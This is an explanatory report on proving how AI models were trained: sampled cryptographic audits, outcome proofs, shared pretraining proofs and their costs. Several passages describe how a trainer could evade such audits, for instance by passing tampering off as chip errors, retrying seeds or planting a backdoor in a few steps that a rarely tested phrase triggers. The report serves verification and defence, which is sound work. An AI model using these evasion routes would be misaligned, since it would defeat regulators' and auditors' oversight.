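The cost of the challenges depends on how many the auditor makes. A full-step challenge takes about 2.6 × 10^13 equations. If 1,024 GPUs each prove a million equations per second, or about 10^9 together, the proof takes about 7 hours and costs about $14,000. Smaller challenges check one operation, one layer or a few consecutive layers. The researchers suggest a mix for a run of 100,000 steps:

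| Challenge | Number | Time for each on 1,024 GPUs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | 20 seconds | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | 1.8 minutes | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | 11 minutes | $36,000 |
| Full step | 10 | 7 hours | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about 0.33% of an assumed $100 million training budget. If the run were twice as long, the same number of challenges would be just as likely to catch cheating that affects 1% of the steps.

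An auditor could check only total compute for $15,000–25,000. The network device's count would reveal extra training steps, and a larger model would not match the committed description. If the trainer used twice the data it had committed to, seven random checks of the inputs would detect this with 99% probability. The data check would have to change for RL, because the trainer can't commit to rollouts before the model has generated them.

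Protection against an unknown kind of cheating costs much more. For the worst case, the researchers allow for 500 to 1,000 random challenges, which cost $7–14 million. With training overhead, the total is 9–24% of the budget, higher than the single-digit percentage in the paper's abstract, which covers only the training overhead.

Sampling makes the saving from proving only one stage small relative to the training budget. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining and $100 million on RL, with a training overhead of 5% and the same mix of challenges for either proof. A sampled proof of RL costs about $5.3 million and one of the whole run about $10.3 million, so S is still about 1.9. But the $5 million difference is 2.5% of the $200 million training budget, so a developer who can afford a sampled proof of RL can probably afford one of pretraining too.

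### How little a challenge covers

The full-step challenge is smaller than its name suggests, because the calculation assumes only 2,048 tokens. Over 100,000 steps, a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite for Llama 3.1 405B, would process about 156 million tokens per step, which is about 76,000 times as many.

Each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the step, so checking the gradients of a whole step at the same sampling rate would take about 2,000 times as many equations. The auditor would more likely check a small part of each step, picked at random, which gives the trainer another chance to cheat undetected.

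The proof takes about 7,400 GPU-hours even for 2,048 tokens. One H100 running at half its peak speed trains on those tokens in about 10 seconds, so the proof takes more than two million times as much GPU time. That overhead is far higher than VeriLoRA's, which was in the hundreds, even though this proof doesn't check every entry. The sampled design keeps the total proving compute low only by proving a tiny part of the run.

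At VeriLoRA's measured rate, a single A100 could prove the same amount of arithmetic in about six hours. But VeriLoRA uses fixed-point numbers, so its values wouldn't match hashes of the floating-point values from training. Xia and colleagues list finding number formats that suit both training and proofs as an open problem. If developers could train in such a format without making the model worse, each challenge might take about a thousand times less compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that training entirely in eight-bit integers would also make the random-vector shortcut work, but no frontier developer pretrains that way.

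### What sampling can miss

Checking a thousand random steps is very likely to expose widespread cheating. If 1% of all steps are wrong, the chance of missing every one is about 4 × 10^-5. But if only one step in 100,000 is wrong, the auditor has about a 1% chance of finding it.

The mix of challenges that needs less compute is even less likely to catch cheating. Suppose the trainer tampers with one layer in 1% of the steps. If the auditor spreads the challenges evenly, it will miss the tampering more than a third of the time, even if every challenge to a tampered layer exposes it.

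Whether sampling is good enough depends on what the trainer has to lose. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring AI agreements between rival countries, applies a standard rule from cryptography that a cheater who needs secrecy will hold back if the chance of discovery times the penalty exceeds the gain. Sampling works well against a company that would have to break the rules thousands of times to benefit, but poorly against one that needs only a few bad steps to plant a backdoor.

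A failed check also doesn't prove anyone cheated. Chips occasionally make errors without reporting them, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. A trainer could try to pass off one deliberate change as a chip error, and the researchers say that telling the two apart is an open problem.

The trainer must also be able to reproduce any step the auditor picks. One copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so keeping a copy for each of the 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The trainer could instead save occasional checkpoints and replay the steps between them. Alternatively, the auditor could check each block of 100 steps before the trainer deletes its weights, but would then need a new secret seed for each block.

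### How close sampled proofs are to use

Nobody has built the whole system. The slowdown from repeatable arithmetic has been measured, but the proving overhead is estimated from assumed proving speeds and equation counts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and listed thirteen open problems.

The design covers only the pretraining of dense models and would need to be extended to cover RL and sparse models. DeepSeek, Meituan, Reflection AI and Cursor all trained sparse models, so the design doesn't yet cover the models with the highest published shares of post-training compute. The researchers' premise that pretraining is the largest block of compute is also false for Beam and Composer, according to their developers' figures.

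A proof that covers RL would also have to include the rollouts and rewards. A learned reward model would need its own proof of training, so the researchers recommend starting with mathematics and code, where a fixed program can compute the reward. Proving training across several sites is another open problem, and it would have to be solved for a run like Composer 2's, which had rollouts on two continents.

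The researchers describe proving backpropagation, the backward pass through the model, as the riskiest part of the plan. Their statements about earlier work on it differ in scope:

- In the review of earlier systems, they credit VeriLoRA with proving the forward pass, backward pass and update for LoRA fine-tuning, and they mention zkDL's proofs for networks with tens of millions of parameters.
- In the overview of open problems, they write that a proof of backpropagation with at least 10^6 parameters "has never been demonstrated".
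- In the detailed entry for the problem, they limit the claim to a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic.

The overview's statement is wrong if it covers every kind of arithmetic. *zkDL* (2023) presented proofs of backpropagation through a common layer type, and both zkDL and Kaizen proved training updates for networks with about 10 million parameters. The narrower statement is consistent with this work. The researchers aim to produce a proof for a transformer with at least a million parameters whose gradients match the GPU's exactly. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

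Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), a funding request by one of the paper's authors, says the research would most likely fail by finding only secure protocols that are too expensive or affordable ones that are open to attack. The draft on monitoring international agreements is similarly cautious. Its main plan is to rerun sampled work in a sealed facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature.

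Xia and colleagues describe a system that saves commitments to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later reruns sampled parts in trusted hardware. It slowed training by 11–36%, and for a 14-billion-parameter model it stored 179–304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples. Those figures come from a different design, but they suggest that the 2–10% estimate may be optimistic.

### Proving the result instead of the training

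Another approach is to prove something about the finished model rather than its training. In zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues, the auditor first fixes a way of scoring the model and a range of acceptable scores. The trainer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the trainer can't tune the model to the test. Finally, the trainer runs the model on that text and proves the score.

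The proof covers one forward pass and no training steps, so proving it takes the same amount of work whether RL took 2% of the compute or 85%. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving the covered operations takes 131 seconds on an A100, and verifying the proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes roughly another half hour, but the trainer can reuse that commitment for later tests.

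At this rate, proving a score on a million tokens would take about 71 GPU-hours, or $142 at $2 an hour. The researchers got the 131 seconds by adding up separate times for the model's main operations, not by timing one complete proof. They ran the operations on artificial data and estimated some of the times from other sizes.

An auditor can infer very little from a good score about how the trainer produced the model. The trainer could have used forbidden data, exceeded a compute threshold or copied a competitor's outputs, and the proof would look the same. The proof also wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless the auditor's text happened to trigger it. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the proof as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

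The choice of test text matters even when checking ordinary quality. The researchers cite a model whose loss on biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99 after further training, while its loss on the original kind of text rose from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested only biomedical text would have seen the improvement and missed the worse performance on the original kind.

For a reasoning model, the loss on existing text may also be the wrong measure, because RL rewards correct answers that the model reaches on its own. Proving that the model solved a set of problems means proving that it generated the solutions. A thousand solutions of 10,000 tokens each would take at least 700 GPU-hours to prove at the rate above, and probably much more because attention takes longer at that length. This is still a tiny fraction of the compute needed to prove the RL.

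An outcome proof is useful mainly when the weights are secret. A bank that receives the finished model from its contractor can run the tests itself without cryptography. A regulator or customer who can only send requests to the model has more use for an outcome proof, but would also need assurance that the developer serves the model it committed to.

For simpler kinds of model, an outcome proof can reveal more about the training. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that a model is close to the best possible one for a committed dataset. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, a small gradient shows that the model is near the bottom:

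distance from the best weights ≤ size of the gradient / λ

where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The amount to prove doesn't grow with the number of training steps, and the set of equations was up to 246 times smaller than in a proof of the whole training process.

The researchers tested the method on logistic regression and support vector machines, two simple kinds of classifier. A language model's loss has many low points, so a small gradient doesn't show that the model is near the best one. Calculating the gradient also takes a complete pass through the dataset. Developers usually pretrain on most of their text only once or a few times, so the method would save little even if the mathematics applied to language models.

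### Sharing one proof of pretraining

A developer that builds m models on one base could prove the base once. The whole-run cost for all of them is then one proof of pretraining plus m proofs of post-training. If the proving overhead is the same in both stages and the models have the same r, the saving factor becomes

S = 1 + 1 / (m × r)

With five models and an r of 10%, sharing the pretraining proof reduces S from 11 to 3.

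| r for each model | S for one model | S for three models | S for ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 57 | 20 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 11 | 4.3 | 2 |
| 100% | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Sharing reduces the compute needed for whole-run proofs but not for stage proofs, so it weakens the case for proving only one stage. Each model still has a complete chain of proofs back to the random starting weights.

Different companies could share a proof too. If Moonshot proved the pretraining of a future Kimi model, every company that built on it could add a proof of its own training. Cursor, for example, could then offer a whole-run proof without seeing Moonshot's data. If 100 models were built on that Kimi model, each with an r of 1%, S would be only 2. Moonshot would have to pay for the pretraining proof, though, and might want to charge for it.

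The pretraining and fine-tuning proofs have to refer to the same checkpoint. Akgül and colleagues publish fingerprints of the states at the start and end of fine-tuning, so a verifier could compare the starting fingerprint with the one at the end of a pretraining proof. This works only if both proof systems store and hash the weights in the same way. If one uses floating-point numbers and the other fixed-point, someone also has to prove that the weights were converted correctly.

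The models must also share all the training that the common proof covers. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute, but the developer redoes the last 20, the mid-training, for each of five models and then spends 10 on RL for each. The common proof then covers only 80 units, and S is 4.6 instead of 3. This may apply to OpenAI, which reportedly built several models on one base but fed new data into mid-training.

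A full proof of pretraining takes too much compute to be practical, even if many models share it. If proving takes 350 times as much compute as training, and 100 models share the proof, each model's share is still 3.5 times the compute used for pretraining. Sharing would be more useful with a sampled proof, because the developer would incur the training overhead only once. But the developer has to make the commitments during pretraining, so it's hard to produce a sampled proof for an existing base model.

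### Proving only a small last stage

A developer could also start the stage proof later. Suppose it spends 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 10^25 on RL and 2 × 10^22 on a final round of fine-tuning. Proving everything after pretraining gives an S of about 2, while proving only the final round gives an S of about 1,000. If a proof takes 350 times as much compute as the training it covers, proving the final round would take about 35% as much compute as the whole training run. Proving the RL as well would take about 175 times as much as the whole run.

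This restores the old saving, but only because the verifier accepts much more without proof. For InstructGPT, the unproved part would have been mainly a base model that predicted text. Here it also includes everything the model learned through RL about reasoning, using tools and earning rewards, along with any hidden objective it picked up.

Some developers have a large last stage. Cursor, for example, finished Composer 2 with a large RL run and keeps training the model after release. Proving only the last stage may suit DeepSeek's V4 better, because a fairly small proof could cover the final distillation, though it would leave all of the specialists' RL unproved.

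A short stage is also easy to repeat until it gives the result the developer wants. Tan, Gascón and colleagues found that a trainer who tried 1,000 random seeds could reverse up to 13.4% of a simple classifier's confident predictions while following the declared procedure each time. Few developers could pretrain a large model 1,000 times, but they could repeat a small fine-tuning run that often. The verifier should therefore help choose the seed, for example by supplying it after the developer has committed to the data.

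If a regulator required proof of only the last stage, a developer could add a trivial final stage and prove only that. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify the starting checkpoint or the kind of training that the proof must cover. The bank doesn't have this problem, because the contractor's whole job is the last stage.

### Comparing the designs

The table applies the designs to a run that uses half of its compute for RL. Full proofs have an assumed overhead of 350, and the table lists the compute each design needs as a multiple of the compute for the whole run.

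| Proof | Cost, in training runs | What the verifier learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every RL step | 175 | The RL followed the declared recipe | Researchers have measured only single steps of LoRA fine-tuning at this scale |
| A sample of the whole run | 0.02–0.10 | Widespread cheating is unlikely | Mostly estimates, and RL still needs an extension |
| A score on chosen text | Far below 0.01 | The model reached that score | Researchers have timed the main operations separately |
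| Every step, with ten models sharing a base | 193 per model | The whole run followed the declared recipe | No pretraining proof exists at this scale |
| A last stage with 0.1% of compute | 0.35 | The last stage followed the declared recipe | Closest to existing systems if the stage uses LoRA |

Proving only a small last stage is the most practical choice for the bank, and it already seems affordable for a small adapter. For a regulator, a sampled proof looks more promising because it could cover total compute and the use of declared data without proving every step. However, the figure for the sampled proof is the least certain in the table. Long rollouts could raise the training overhead, and a thousand random challenges would add several percent to the cost.

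A regulator could combine a sampled proof with outcome proofs on text it chooses. This would make large hidden training runs and false claims about a model's abilities much easier to detect. But it wouldn't reliably catch a backdoor that the developer planted in a few training steps and that responds only to a phrase the regulator doesn't test.
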